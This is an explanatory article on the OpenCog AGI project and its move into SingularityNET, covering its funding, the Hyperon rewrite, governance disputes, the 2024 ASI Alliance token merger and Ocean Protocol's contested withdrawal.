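# OpenCog's ties to SingularityNET, TrueAGI and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

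## What is OpenCog, and how did its development move into SingularityNET?

OpenCog is an open-source software project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle new kinds of problems about as broadly as a human can. It is led by Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and AI researcher. For its first decade, OpenCog depended on small research grants and company sponsorship. In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, which runs a marketplace for AI services and raised its money by selling its own cryptocurrency. OpenCog's development has since moved into SingularityNET. TrueAGI, a company that Goertzel leads, and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a group of cryptocurrency projects, came later.

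OpenCog is built around the Atomspace, a store of knowledge that several reasoning and learning programs share. It holds nodes, which can stand for things or ideas, and links between them. Unlike a link in an ordinary graph, which joins two nodes, a link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes. It can also point to another link or to a whole region of the store, so a programmer can record a statement about a statement ("Tom believes that Sam is a frog"). *Project details for OpenCog*, an early announcement of the software, describes the Atomspace alongside a scheduler for plug-in algorithms. These include PLN, which reasons with uncertain statements, and MOSES, which evolves small programs by variation and selection.

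OpenCog has such different methods share one store because of an idea Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) take the idea from the human brain in *OpenCog Hyperon*. They say that when the brain gets stuck on a problem, it moves the problem from one kind of memory to another. Similarly, when a logical reasoner in OpenCog runs out of useful steps, it could leave the problem in the shared store for a learning algorithm to work on.

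Much of OpenCog's design predates the project. In a 2023 talk Goertzel recalled a late-1990s venture, Webmind, that tried to run a society of pattern-recognising agents across the internet and failed because the technology of the time was inadequate. His team then built the Novamente Cognition Engine around a single Atomspace, and in 2008 released large parts of it as OpenCog. Outside contributors joined, including Linas Vepstas, who wrote a pattern matcher that searches the Atomspace for structures that fit a template. The matcher grew into a programming system in its own right. Developers now call this software OpenCog Classic. According to OpenCog's description of itself, copied in LittleSis, a public database of links between influential people and organisations, the non-profit OpenCog Foundation followed in 2011 to guide development and promote the software in universities.

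### Funders before 2017

OpenCog's founding sponsors were the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Novamente LLC, Goertzel's consulting firm. In January 2008 the institute began paying for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt, according to the news log in OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*. Novamente supplied staff, and Google paid student programmers through its Summer of Code. The log does not include the amounts. Goertzel was the institute's director of research while he ran Novamente, according to his biography in UMBC Ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*.

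OpenCog's first large grant with a documented amount came from Hong Kong. In October 2010 OpenCog announced a two-year project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University to build characters for video games. The budget was US$380,000, most of it from the Hong Kong government's Innovation and Technology Fund, and OpenCog described the project as its largest funded research to date. The announcement survives in LittleSis' *M-Lab Hong Kong Polytechnic University and OpenCog Foundation have/had a generic relationship*. Gino Yu and Wilson Yuen of the university's staff led the work, Goertzel oversaw the AI, and Pitt moved from New Zealand to be technical lead.

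A second project, for 2013 and 2014, applied OpenCog to small humanoid robots. In a January 2013 funding proposal, *Creating Intelligent Humanoid Robots*, Goertzel put the government's funding at HK$2.6 million (about US$342,000), with another US$38,000 due from companies. This funding paid for six people at the level of a doctoral student or junior programmer, and he was seeking more money to add more experienced staff. According to LittleSis' *Funder humanoid robots Hong Kong Innovation And Technology Fund*, the government fund covered 90 per cent and Novamente 10 per cent, while Hanson Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots, contributed two robots. OpenCog has also named Hanson as a major financial supporter, without giving an amount.

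Between 2010 and 2016, the Hong Kong government gave three Polytechnic University projects sponsored by Novamente a total of HK$8.9 million (about US$1.14 million), according to Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026). Drawing on US Justice Department files, the journalist Mycroft reported in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong* that Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, provided at least US$113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015. OpenCog listed Epstein's foundation among its supporters. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

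These sums were modest for a project with OpenCog's aim, and they came with conditions. The Hong Kong money paid for game characters and toy robots, so the developers had to pursue general research through work those applications needed.

### Tokens, treasuries and minting

SingularityNET instead raised money by selling tokens. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, which is a record of transactions shared by many computers so that no single company can rewrite it. The law firm Cooley's *The SAFT Project* (2017) distinguishes a "utility token", which stands for something its holder can consume, such as a service, from a "securities token", which replaces a traditional investment such as a share. SingularityNET presented its token as the way to pay for AI services and vote on how the network should run. Holders can also resell such tokens at the market price, and many people buy tokens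 only to resell them.

An initial coin offering is the first public sale of a new token. Ingram (2017), in *Startup Raises $35 Million in 30 Seconds With Crypto-Currency Offering*, described these sales as a form of crowdfunding in which a company sells tokens to its supporters to pay for future work. The startup in the title is Brave, which was building a web browser. Buyers generally get no share of the company or claim on its profits.

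The organisation behind a token normally keeps some of the supply. Those tokens, its cash and any other cryptocurrency it holds make up its treasury, which funds its work. It can pay people in tokens or sell tokens for money first. Either way, its budget depends on the token's market price, and heavy selling by the organisation can push that price down.

It may also mint, or create, new tokens. Minting gives an organisation something to spend without borrowing or finding a donor, but it dilutes everyone else's share. If the supply doubles, a person who held 1% of the tokens now holds 0.5%. That holding may still keep its value if the new tokens pay for something that increases demand for the token.

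### SingularityNET's design and token sale

Goertzel's stated motive was political as much as technical. He objected that a few companies were hiring the AI researchers and buying the start-ups. Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) quotes him telling Wired that human-level AI would otherwise come from "these big corporations". He later recalled thinking in the 1990s, before blockchains existed, that an AGI should run on a network under decentralised control.

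SingularityNET planned a marketplace of AI agents, each a program offering some service. A robot maker might buy speech from one agent and face recognition from another. An agent that received a large job could also subcontract part of it to another agent and pay in tokens. In white paper passages quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, SingularityNET argued that a cryptocurrency made such exchanges flexible, with smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically) working behind an ordinary software interface. According to Built on Cardano, a directory of blockchain projects, the marketplace accepted only the token as payment. This tied demand for the token to demand for the services.

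Voting rights were less democratic than the publicity suggested. *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*, a guide for prospective buyers, describes rules that required both a good rating and a high "staking reputation" to take part in governance. An agent's owner could raise its staking reputation by buying more tokens for it.

The OpenCog Foundation, Hanson Robotics, Novamente and the blockchain consultancy Vulpem formed the SingularityNET Foundation to build and supervise the network. OpenCog's software was to power some of the services for sale and, more ambitiously, to act as a "general-intelligence core" for the network of agents. In its revised white paper, SingularityNET (2019) listed a more modest, nearer-term use of OpenCog among the services under development, a dialogue engine for social robots called GHOST.

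SingularityNET opened its token sale on 21 December 2017, with a limit of 5 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) per person for the first 24 hours. The next day, in a press release carried by FinSMEs (2017), it announced that it had raised $36 million against demand of $361 million, and that the tokens had sold out less than 60 seconds after the sale opened to the public. SingularityNET's email to buyers, reposted as *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs*, gave the time as 66 seconds and counted more than 4,000 participants. Buyers took all 500 million tokens on offer, according to Invest in Blockchain's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, which works out at an average of 7.2 cents each.

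Those 500 million were half of the total supply. The table gives the planned division from *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*, with each part valued at that average price.

| Recipient | Share | Tokens | Value at 7.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in the sale | 50% | 500 million | $36.0 million |
| Reward pool | 20% | 200 million | $14.4 million |
| Founders | 18% | 180 million | $13.0 million |
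| SingularityNET Foundation | 8% | 80 million | $5.8 million |
| Campaign supporters | 4% | 40 million | $2.9 million |

The founders' tokens and the reward pool were released gradually, on a vesting schedule. The founders' allocation was more than twice the foundation's, so at the start most of the foundation's resources came from what token buyers had paid. They had paid in ETH, Ethereum's cryptocurrency, so SingularityNET's budget rose and fell with the price of ETH for as long as it held the proceeds in that form.

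Even so, $36 million was about thirty times what the Hong Kong government had granted over six years. In a post on his website titled *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". But SingularityNET had sold the tokens as a means of using a marketplace, and it had to build that marketplace with the same money, so the $36 million was never solely a research budget for OpenCog.

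The token was first sold as AGI and was renamed AGIX before July 2023, when the South Korean exchange Coinone listed it. By then the supply had grown from the original 1 billion tokens. Coinone's *AGIX digital asset info* lists 1.3 billion tokens issued, a maximum of 2 billion, and a monthly issue that is 98.5 per cent of the previous month's, so the rate of minting halves roughly every four years. Someone who bought 10 million tokens in 2017 and kept them would have seen their share of the supply fall from 1 per cent to about 0.77 per cent by July 2023, and would hold 0.5 per cent at the maximum.

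### From OpenCog Classic to Hyperon

OpenCog moved into SingularityNET largely through its people. Goertzel's 2019 Milken Institute biography lists him as chief executive of SingularityNET, chairman of the OpenCog Foundation and chief scientist of Hanson Robotics. Cassio Pennachin, who had helped to lead the Novamente team, became SingularityNET's chief technology officer. The team list in CryptoSlate's *About SingularityNET* also includes three OpenCog developers: Vepstas as an AI researcher, Nil Geisweiller as an AGI developer and Eddie Monroe as an AI developer. The list doesn't show whether these roles were paid, and new crypto ventures had good reason to display well-known names. But OpenCog described SingularityNET as a major financial supporter, so at least some of this work was probably paid.

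The larger change was a decision to rewrite the software as OpenCog Hyperon. By about 2020, OpenCog Classic had become hard to scale and hard to use. Two developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a library for building neural networks, to combine logical reasoning with deep learning. The combination worked poorly because OpenCog ran far slower than the neural networks, especially when those ran on graphics chips. Several OpenCog developers began to consider rebuilding the system nearly from scratch, partly to bring newer mathematics into its core. This history comes from Goertzel's 2023 talk and from the paper by Goertzel and colleagues, so it is the account of the people who chose the rewrite, given about three years afterwards.

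Hyperon keeps the Atomspace but changes how programs use it. In OpenCog Classic, Vepstas's pattern matcher had gradually taken on a lot of program logic, so a search could also transform what it found. The Hyperon team simplified the matcher and moved that logic into a new programming language, MeTTa. If the Atomspace holds the entries "Sam is a frog" and "Sophia is a robot", a MeTTa program can search for every x such that "x is a robot" and build a new statement from the result, Sophia. MeTTa programs are themselves entries in the Atomspace, so one program can find another, reason about it and rewrite it, which the designers see as a route to a system that improves its own code.

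Goertzel and colleagues name Potapov, Andre Senna and Matt Ikle as major co-creators of Hyperon. Senna was another veteran of Novamente. Potapov and Bogdanov were the core developers of MeTTa, and Greg Meredith worked with them and Adam Vandervorst on a formal definition of how the language behaves. Goertzel listed SingularityNET, TrueAGI and OpenCog as his affiliations on the 2023 paper, which discusses how Hyperon fits into SingularityNET's network. Vepstas, Geisweiller and Monroe are not among its fourteen authors, who caution that the list omits some major contributors to Hyperon.

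The rewrite left two codebases under the OpenCog name. The ASI Alliance presents Hyperon as SingularityNET's architecture for AGI. In 2025, OpenCog still described the older Atomspace on its original GitHub page as "active, stable and supported".

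## Who builds and controls Hyperon now?

The SingularityNET Foundation directs the development of Hyperon. The main code is in a GitHub account that bears TrueAGI's name. Goertzel leads both the SingularityNET Foundation and TrueAGI, and also heads the OpenCog Foundation, which guided the original software. In 2026 he announced plans for another organisation, OpenBGI, to take over governance of the code.

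### The three organisations

The OpenCog Foundation, a non-profit, now appears to have a small part in Hyperon. SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, by an elected advisory council, describes how SingularityNET worked in the spring of 2024. It lists Hyperon as one of three major platforms the SingularityNET Foundation was developing, along with the AI marketplace and a blockchain called HyperCycle. When the ASI Alliance announced a new version of Hyperon in November 2025, it credited the SingularityNET Foundation and its partners and did not mention the OpenCog Foundation.

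The SingularityNET Foundation moved from Amsterdam to Zug, a Swiss centre for blockchain companies, according to the press release *SingularityNET Arrives In Switzerland Counseled By STORM Partners* (Newsfile, February 2024). A few months later, the council described the move as still under way. Both may be right, since a foundation can open in a new country well before moving its contracts and assets there. The council counted board members, employees, contractors and token holders as the foundation's membership, but did not name the board members. A foundation has no shareholders, so buying tokens does not make anyone an owner.

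Much less is known about TrueAGI, a company that existed by October 2023, when Goertzel listed it as one of his affiliations on the Hyperon paper. CoinDesk's *Dr Ben Goertzel*, a 2024 conference profile, calls it an "enterprise AI firm", meaning that it sells to businesses. DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI* gives its name as TrueAGI Inc., which suggests a corporation. Neither source gives a founding date or names an owner, investor, product or customer.

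The council listed TrueAGI among fourteen "spinoffs" of SingularityNET. Spinoffs that still receive money from the foundation remain part of its structure. Once they become independent, they have no formal legal ties to SingularityNET and no duty to keep working with it. The council did not say whether TrueAGI was a project that the foundation financed or a separate business that answered to its own shareholders.

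Goertzel also leads the ASI Alliance and the AGI Society, a research association. The society's *Governance* lists him as chair of its first board in 2011, with Matt Ikle, a co-creator of Hyperon, as treasurer. Sharing a leader makes it easy for these organisations to work together. But if the SingularityNET Foundation wanted to give away software that TrueAGI wanted to sell, Goertzel would have a conflict of interest.

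### Who can change the code, and who can copy it

The main implementation of MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, is in a code repository called hyperon-experimental. According to Ecosyste.ms' *hyperon-experimental*, the repository dates from September 2021 and belongs to the GitHub account "trueagi-io". The same account holds MORK, a faster engine for storing and searching Hyperon's knowledge (described in TrueAGI's *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel*). OpenCog Classic is in a different account, "opencog".

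Anyone can propose a change to a public repository on GitHub, but only people with write access can accept it into the official version. TrueAGI's account has 23 repositories and shows no public members, which is not unusual because GitHub lets people keep their membership private. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the account whether the people who can accept changes work for TrueAGI, SingularityNET or both.

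The account's name also doesn't show who owns the copyright. Copyright in code normally belongs to the programmers who wrote it, or to their employers, unless they sign it over. If SingularityNET's employees wrote much of Hyperon, the foundation may own code published under TrueAGI's name.

For most users, the licence matters more than the owner. Hyperon-experimental has the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software, even as part of a closed commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. The owners could publish later versions on stricter terms, but people who already had the MIT version could keep using and developing it.

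Other parts of Hyperon have different licences. Open Hub lists *metta-wam*, another program for running MeTTa, under version 3 of the GNU Lesser General Public License. This licence also allows commercial use, but a company that distributes a modified version must publish the source code of its changes. A business building on Hyperon would therefore have to check each component's licence.

Hyperon-experimental had 59 forks, or copies that can be developed separately, by February 2025. One belongs to a developer on GitHub whose other projects include translations of older AI algorithms into MeTTa. The number of forks is weak evidence of how many people would continue the work without TrueAGI or SingularityNET, because developers also usually make a fork to propose a change to the official version.

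Anyone who wanted to continue Hyperon alone would start with the code and its published documentation. They would have to find their own programmers and computers, and persuade other users to follow them. They would probably also need a new name, since the MIT licence grants rights to the software but not to a project's trademarks.

### OpenCog Classic without SingularityNET

OpenCog Classic's open code is still being developed, although most of its funding went elsewhere. Its maintainers sort the repositories by condition on the account's front page. Of these, they support the Atomspace and the software around it, including a network server, a system for saving data to disk and Link Grammar, a tool for analysing sentences. They are also researching programs that learn symbolic structure from data and ways to connect the Atomspace to the outside world.

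They have abandoned much of the rest, including PLN, the original MOSES, the attention system, the GHOST dialogue engine and the code for Hanson's robots. One group of projects is described only as "Being developed by Singularity.net", which presumably refers to Hyperon.

Several of the abandoned parts are central to Goertzel's plans. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026), Goertzel listed both PLN and the attention system among the ingredients of his approach to AGI. So the two projects now differ in purpose as well as code. Classic is now mainly a database with some research on learning attached, while the Hyperon team is still trying to build the full set of cooperating algorithms that OpenCog set out to build in 2008.

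Little connects the two codebases. The maintainers began experimenting with running Hyperon on top of the old Atomspace to keep the two compatible, but they list this work among the immature projects that "haven't taken off yet". They don't give their own reasons for the split.

OpenCog says the commercial projects it mentions "don't pay the bills." The maintainers have more ideas than time or funds, and they invite bored programmers and graduate students to help. They also offer paid support to businesses. Linas Vepstas is the contact for both.

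### Hyperon Alpha 1

In November 2025, SingularityNET and its partners released Hyperon Alpha 1, an early version for developers to test, as Mitchell (2025) reported in *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*. They announced it at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, together with a test version of ASI:Chain, a blockchain on which AI programs are meant to trade and cooperate.

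The release was mostly about speed and scale, where Classic had been weak. Goertzel told DL News that MORK makes the Atomspace fast and lets many processes use it at once. A second component, DAS, spreads one Atomspace across a cluster of computers. A third, MeTTa-IL, is an intermediate language. A compiler translates a MeTTa program into MeTTa-IL and then into code for different kinds of system. Developers can also write prototypes in a form close to Python.

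MORK's developers say that it could speed up important uses by "thousands to millions of times", but the alliance's announcement included no measurements. The alliance said that Hyperon was fast on "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks", such as searching a large graph for a particular structure, and that denser workloads would have to wait for later modules. Neural networks, which developers had struggled to combine with Classic, depend heavily on dense arithmetic. Goertzel said that there was "still work to be done on the framework".

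The alliance also promised technology in which "no single company holds the keys". The MIT licence partly supports that promise, since no company can stop people from using the MeTTa code already published under it. But the official version is still in one company's GitHub account. The alliance plans to use MeTTa as the main language for smart contracts on ASI:Chain, so whoever controls the official version will also have some influence over the blockchain.

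### How SingularityNET governs itself

The blueprint is a detailed, critical account of power inside SingularityNET. The Supervisory Council that produced it was elected on 24 October 2023 for a six-month term, according to Jengar's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Releases Final Supervisory Council Progress Update* (2024). Fewer than 100 people voted. Two of the council's three members, Grace Rachmany and Daniel Ospina, were among the blueprint's main authors.

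The foundation paid for the blueprint, and one of its staff, Esther Galfalvi, was another main author, which makes the criticisms harder to dismiss as an outsider's attack. But the council had publicly opposed the foundation over the 2024 token merger, and council members were still unhappy about how the foundation handled that vote.

They described the foundation as a hierarchical organisation that worked much like any other centralised one, but with token holders. Its leaders, "particularly Dr. Ben Goertzel", set the strategy, which in practice meant developing his ideas about AGI and finding money and partners for them. The table shows who made the main decisions in 2024, based on the council's account and the ASI Alliance's description of Deep Funding, SingularityNET's grant programme.

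| Decision | Who prepared or made it | What token holders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for AGI research | Foundation leaders, mainly Goertzel | No formal say |
| Development of Hyperon | The foundation's own teams | No formal say |
| Division of newly minted tokens | The foundation | Vote yes or no |
| Merger with other tokens | The foundation, in private talks | Vote yes or no |
| Deep Funding grants | Applicants | Vote on proposals; the foundation approved spending |

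SingularityNET's 2019 white paper had promised token holders a growing role, with one vote per token. Holders would vote on minor changes for the first two years and on major ones for the next two, with 51 per cent enough to pass. From the fifth year, a major change would need 65 per cent.

The foundation kept control of the process, however. Only it could call a vote, and it decided which wallets qualified and on what date to count their tokens. It also held so many tokens that the council believed it could control the result. A 65 per cent threshold offers limited protection against a holder of that size. If the foundation cast 40 per cent of all votes, for example, it could block any proposal by itself and pass one with the support of only about 42 per cent of the other votes.

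Even the council found some of the rules unclear. It wrote that changes to the division of tokens needed a 65 per cent majority, but also that the vote on the current division had been advisory. It could not say whether anyone except the foundation could propose a change.

The foundation also controlled the money. Its finance department held the keys to the wallets of the grant programme, the volunteer ambassadors and the council itself. The council estimated that the foundation could cut off almost any of these groups within three months. Tokens set aside for a group gave it no votes, and no rule required an outside audit of the foundation's accounts.

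No group outside the foundation had input into Hyperon's core development. The council thought central control suited a project at Hyperon's stage and recommended moving the work into grant programmes slowly, once those programmes ran well. It was more worried that nobody was overseeing the ethics or safety of the foundation's decisions about AGI. One of its ideas was an independent safety council, with its own funding, that would review all code before release.

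The council's mandate ended on 31 May 2024. The council had asked for a successor with four members, staggered terms and control of its own wallet. In September, Jengar reported that SingularityNET had thanked the council, noted disagreements on several points and said it would take time to absorb the findings. By then the merger had created another council for the whole alliance, with a say in token releases and new members.

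### The OpenBGI plan

In 2026, Goertzel proposed putting the code under a new organisation, OpenBGI (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence"). He argues that if a single faction can capture the infrastructure for AGI, one almost certainly will. His main example is OpenAI, which he describes as a commercial company attached to a non-profit with "no money and no teeth". He also makes the business argument that governments and regulated industries will hesitate to build on a system that one board decision or takeover could redirect.

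OpenBGI is to have two parts. The OpenBGI Foundation would hold "irrevocable governance" over the mission and the open-source research code, which includes Hyperon and a separate neural network project. OpenBGI Labs would do the commercial work through joint ventures in fields such as medicine, robotics and software development. SingularityNET would continue to help develop the code, and the wider alliance would provide decentralised distribution and, where needed, tokens.

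When Goertzel published the plan, OpenBGI was still looking for managers, researchers and investors, and he wrote that the operating organisation was "not yet built". He named no registered company, board or charter, and announced no transfer of code, copyright or trademarks from SingularityNET, TrueAGI or the OpenCog Foundation.

Goertzel has not explained how the governance would be made irrevocable. The MIT licence already makes it very hard for anyone to take back the published MeTTa code. To govern future versions, the OpenBGI Foundation would need to control the official repositories and the Hyperon name, and it would need money to pay developers. If SingularityNET kept employing the programmers and the code stayed in TrueAGI's account, the new foundation would depend on both to carry out its decisions.

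It would also need rules that its leaders could not rewrite, and someone outside with the power to enforce them. Goertzel says people should not trust any one party with the first human-level AI, "including my own sweet self", but he does not say who would appoint the foundation's board. His post also leaves out TrueAGI, although OpenBGI Labs would sell much the same technology to some of the same kinds of customers.

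## What did the 2024 token merger join, and what became of the alliance?

In 2024, SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol agreed to merge their cryptocurrencies into one token, while each organisation kept its own leaders, staff and treasury. Ocean left the alliance in October 2025, and Fetch.ai sued Ocean a month later. SingularityNET and Fetch.ai remain, along with CUDOS, a cloud computing provider that joined in 2024.

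### What the partners wanted

Fetch.ai runs a blockchain for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for businesses and other users. Its founder, Humayun Sheikh, was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon started Ocean Protocol, an exchange where people can sell access to data. Until the merger, customers had to pay with AGIX on SingularityNET, FET on Fetch.ai and OCEAN on Ocean.

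Goertzel's reason for the merger was political, much like his reason for founding SingularityNET. He argued in the partners' press release, published by ITWeb Africa as *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), that no "particular party with their own biased interests" should own AGI. He said the three projects would have more power together to take on the big technology companies. Pon's reason was more commercial, since one token could pay for data and computing across all three networks. The partners also said that McConaghy, like Goertzel and Sheikh, was focused on making AGI a reality.

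Goertzel said the combined network should launch a "decentralized neural-symbolic AGI system", a description that fits Hyperon. The merger gave Hyperon a shared currency, but it didn't commit anyone to pay for such a system or give Hyperon a claim on Fetch.ai's or Ocean's money. In Fetch.ai's announcement, *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), the partners said that each foundation was "still free to do as they like" and would keep its own token treasury.

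### How AGIX and OCEAN became FET

The partners used Fetch.ai's token as the base. They recorded the supply and value of all three tokens on 25 March 2024, announced the merger two days later and planned to open voting on 2 April. Conversion began on 1 July.

Each AGIX became 0.433350 FET and each OCEAN became 0.433226 FET. The partners had calculated these rates from the snapshot of 25 March, so having fewer tokens did not in itself make anyone poorer.

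Fetch.ai had to mint about 1.48 billion FET to exchange for the other two tokens. The table breaks down the planned total of 2.63055 billion.

| Original token | Maximum supply | FET per token | Resulting FET | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FET | 1,153 million | 1 | 1,153 million | 44% |
| AGIX | 2,000 million | 0.433350 | 867 million | 33% |
| OCEAN | 1,410 million | 0.433226 | 611 million | 23% |

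The AGIX maximum comes from the exchange Coinone's listing. The OCEAN maximum follows from the ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, which gives 719.1 million OCEAN as 51 per cent of the supply. The original FET figure is the total minus the newly minted tokens.

AGIX therefore accounted for a third of the combined supply. SingularityNET was still minting AGIX, so part of the new FET was for AGIX that had not yet been minted. Someone who held 1 per cent of the maximum FET supply before the merger held about 0.44 per cent afterwards, though the token now served three platforms.

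The partners valued the combined supply at $7.5 billion. This "fully diluted" value is the market price multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist, not money the alliance could spend on research.

### Did holders have to convert?

Sources disagree about whether token holders had to convert. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024) describes the conversion as mandatory and says AGIX and OCEAN were worthless until converted. In The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, James Hunt called it voluntary and wrote that unconverted tokens remained valid.

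Fetch.ai explained in *Navigating the ASI Token Merger* (2024) that exchanges such as Binance would convert their customers' AGIX and OCEAN automatically. People who held tokens in their own wallets could convert them through a website or do nothing. The partners set no deadline and said holders could wait ten years if they wished.

But Fetch.ai also told holders to expect exchanges to stop listing AGIX and OCEAN, which would make unconverted tokens harder to sell. Some exchanges kept OCEAN anyway, including Coinbase and Kraken, where it still traded in October 2025. Mayer Brown warned that converting would probably create a tax obligation for holders in the United States.

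### The alliance's rules

The partners planned a new foundation in Singapore, guided by a council. Sheikh was to be chairman and Goertzel chief executive, with McConaghy and Pon as the other members. The alliance's legal entity, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, is a Singapore company, according to CryptoRank.

Mayer Brown summarised the rules proposed in the partners' Vision Paper. The alliance would need a two-thirds vote of the council and a majority vote of token holders to admit a member, increase the token supply or change the council's constitution. Each of the three foundations would then have to ratify the decision before it became binding.

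A two-thirds majority on the four-member council required three votes, so Pon and McConaghy, both from Ocean, could together block a proposal that Sheikh and Goertzel supported. Any one foundation, including SingularityNET, could also block a major change by refusing to ratify it.

The lawyers compared the alliance to a joint venture, in which companies set up a separate business together while continuing to run their own. They saw advantages in this, since each project could keep its own priorities and would survive if the alliance failed. But they pointed out that the council had no fiduciary duty to token holders, meaning no legal obligation to put the holders' interests first, whereas a company's directors normally owe such a duty to the company. The partners also had no duty to develop products together, even though they shared a token.

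The merger also created a practical problem, because SingularityNET and Ocean would no longer have separate groups of token holders to consult once AGIX and OCEAN had merged into FET. Mayer Brown found it unclear how the two foundations would then ratify anything or identify their own members.

### How each partner approved the merger

The partners had said that the merger depended on majority approval from their communities, but their procedures differed widely. Fetch.ai required three votes of its token holders, on merging the token, joining with Ocean and joining with SingularityNET. SingularityNET required a supermajority, though this was a limited safeguard because its foundation held so many tokens. CoinGape reported that AGIX holders had endorsed the plan. Ocean approved the merger without a token-holder vote, according to Mayer Brown.

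### CUDOS joins

The alliance accepted CUDOS after a community vote in September 2024. It wanted access to CUDOS's network of cloud computers to support larger AI projects.

CUDOS holders got worse terms than holders of the founding members' tokens, who had paid only ordinary transaction fees to convert. According to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*, the basic rate was 112.427 CUDOS for 1 FET, and a 5 per cent merger fee raised this to about 118.344. Someone with 1 million CUDOS therefore received about 8,450 FET instead of 8,895, and had to wait between 3 and 10 months for all of it. The merger added about 88.9 million FET, raising the planned total by 3.4 per cent to roughly 2.72 billion.

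The ASI Alliance's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Vision Paper*, an addendum to the original, then proposed adding PAAL AI, a chatbot maker. Fetch.ai did not mention PAAL when it listed the alliance's participants in October 2025, so the proposal had probably failed or stalled.

### Ocean leaves

On 9 October 2025, the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors from the alliance and resigned as a member, with immediate effect. The Block reported that Ocean wanted independent funding and more control over its token. Ocean planned to use part of the profits from its spin-out businesses to buy and destroy OCEAN, reducing the supply. That plan made little sense while the merger was supposed to replace OCEAN with FET.

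The organisations had never merged, so Ocean could leave in a day and keep its staff and treasury. The tokens were harder to separate because holders had already exchanged about 81 per cent of all OCEAN for nearly 500 million FET, and Ocean's resignation did not reverse those exchanges.

The alliance responded publicly that "transitions are natural" and that its technology would not suffer. Its directors took a harder line in ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*. They said Ocean appeared to have broken its contractual obligations to Fetch.ai and SingularityNET, and they objected in particular to Ocean's suggestion that exchanges might list OCEAN again. They suspended the bridge, which exchanged the old tokens for FET, while they took legal advice. Holders who had trusted the promise that conversion would have no deadline could no longer convert their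 tokens through the bridge, at least for a time.

The two sides also disagreed about FET that Fetch.ai had not yet paid into the bridge. The board asked its lawyers whether the community could decide what to do with 110 million of these tokens, including whether to destroy them. Ocean argued that the merger agreement still required Fetch.ai to pay in 110.9 million, as Bondarev reported in *Ocean Protocol Rejects $100 Million Token Theft Claims After ASI Alliance Exit* (2025). At the agreed rate, that would convert about 256 million of the 270 million OCEAN still outstanding.

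### The dispute over 661 million OCEAN

The larger dispute concerns almost half of all OCEAN tokens. In May 2023, Ocean placed 719.1 million tokens in a wallet "for community incentives" and sent another 77.8 million to a wallet belonging to OceanDAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that is supposed to make decisions through its members' votes and programs on a blockchain. In the Vision Paper of April 2024, all three partners wrote that about 700 million OCEAN would still go to community incentives after the merger.

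In late June 2025, OceanDAO's assets went to Ocean Expeditions, a new entity in the Cayman Islands. Ocean has said that Pon is its sole director, although he is one of several people who hold keys to its wallets. On 1 July, Ocean Expeditions converted 661,218,319 OCEAN into about 286.5 million FET. Ocean left the alliance three months later.

Every holder was invited to convert under the merger, and the amounts match the standard rate of 0.433226 exactly. Fetch.ai's dispute is over whether the people behind Ocean Expeditions had the right to take these tokens and sell them.

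The blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps traced nearly 270 million of the FET to the exchange Binance or to a dealer that arranges private sales. Unchained reported that Bubblemaps valued these transfers at $120 million. Owners usually send tokens to an exchange to sell them, but a transfer doesn't prove a sale. Ocean has said that Ocean Expeditions raised about $22.4 million for the community. If that was the full price of 270 million FET, each token sold for about 8 cents, while Bubblemaps' valuation implies 44 cents. Either Ocean's figure leaves out some of the proceeds, or Ocean Expeditions did not sell everything it sent.

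Sheikh accused Ocean of taking the tokens "unethically and unlawfully". He offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify who controlled OceanDAO's wallet. Ocean called his claims "false, misleading, and libelous". It said that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions had signed the merger agreement, and that Ocean Expeditions therefore owed the alliance nothing. In Ocean's view, the tokens belong to Ocean Expeditions, which manages them for the community's benefit.

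Ocean's argument is a reasonable answer to the charge that Ocean Expeditions broke the merger agreement, since a contract does not normally bind an organisation that never signed it. It is a weaker answer to the alliance's other question of who authorised the sale of tokens that Ocean had set aside for the community. In its open note, the ASI Alliance asked Ocean to produce a community vote approving the conversion and sales and to explain who had chosen the keyholders, and it proposed a review by neutral contributors. The alliance has documents that support its account of what the tokens were for, but they do not give it ownership of the tokens.

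### Fetch Compute v. Pon

On 24 October, the news site Cointelegraph posted that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to end the dispute, according to a collection of posts by Bubblemaps (2025). But on 4 November, Fetch.ai and three token holders sued in federal court in New York.

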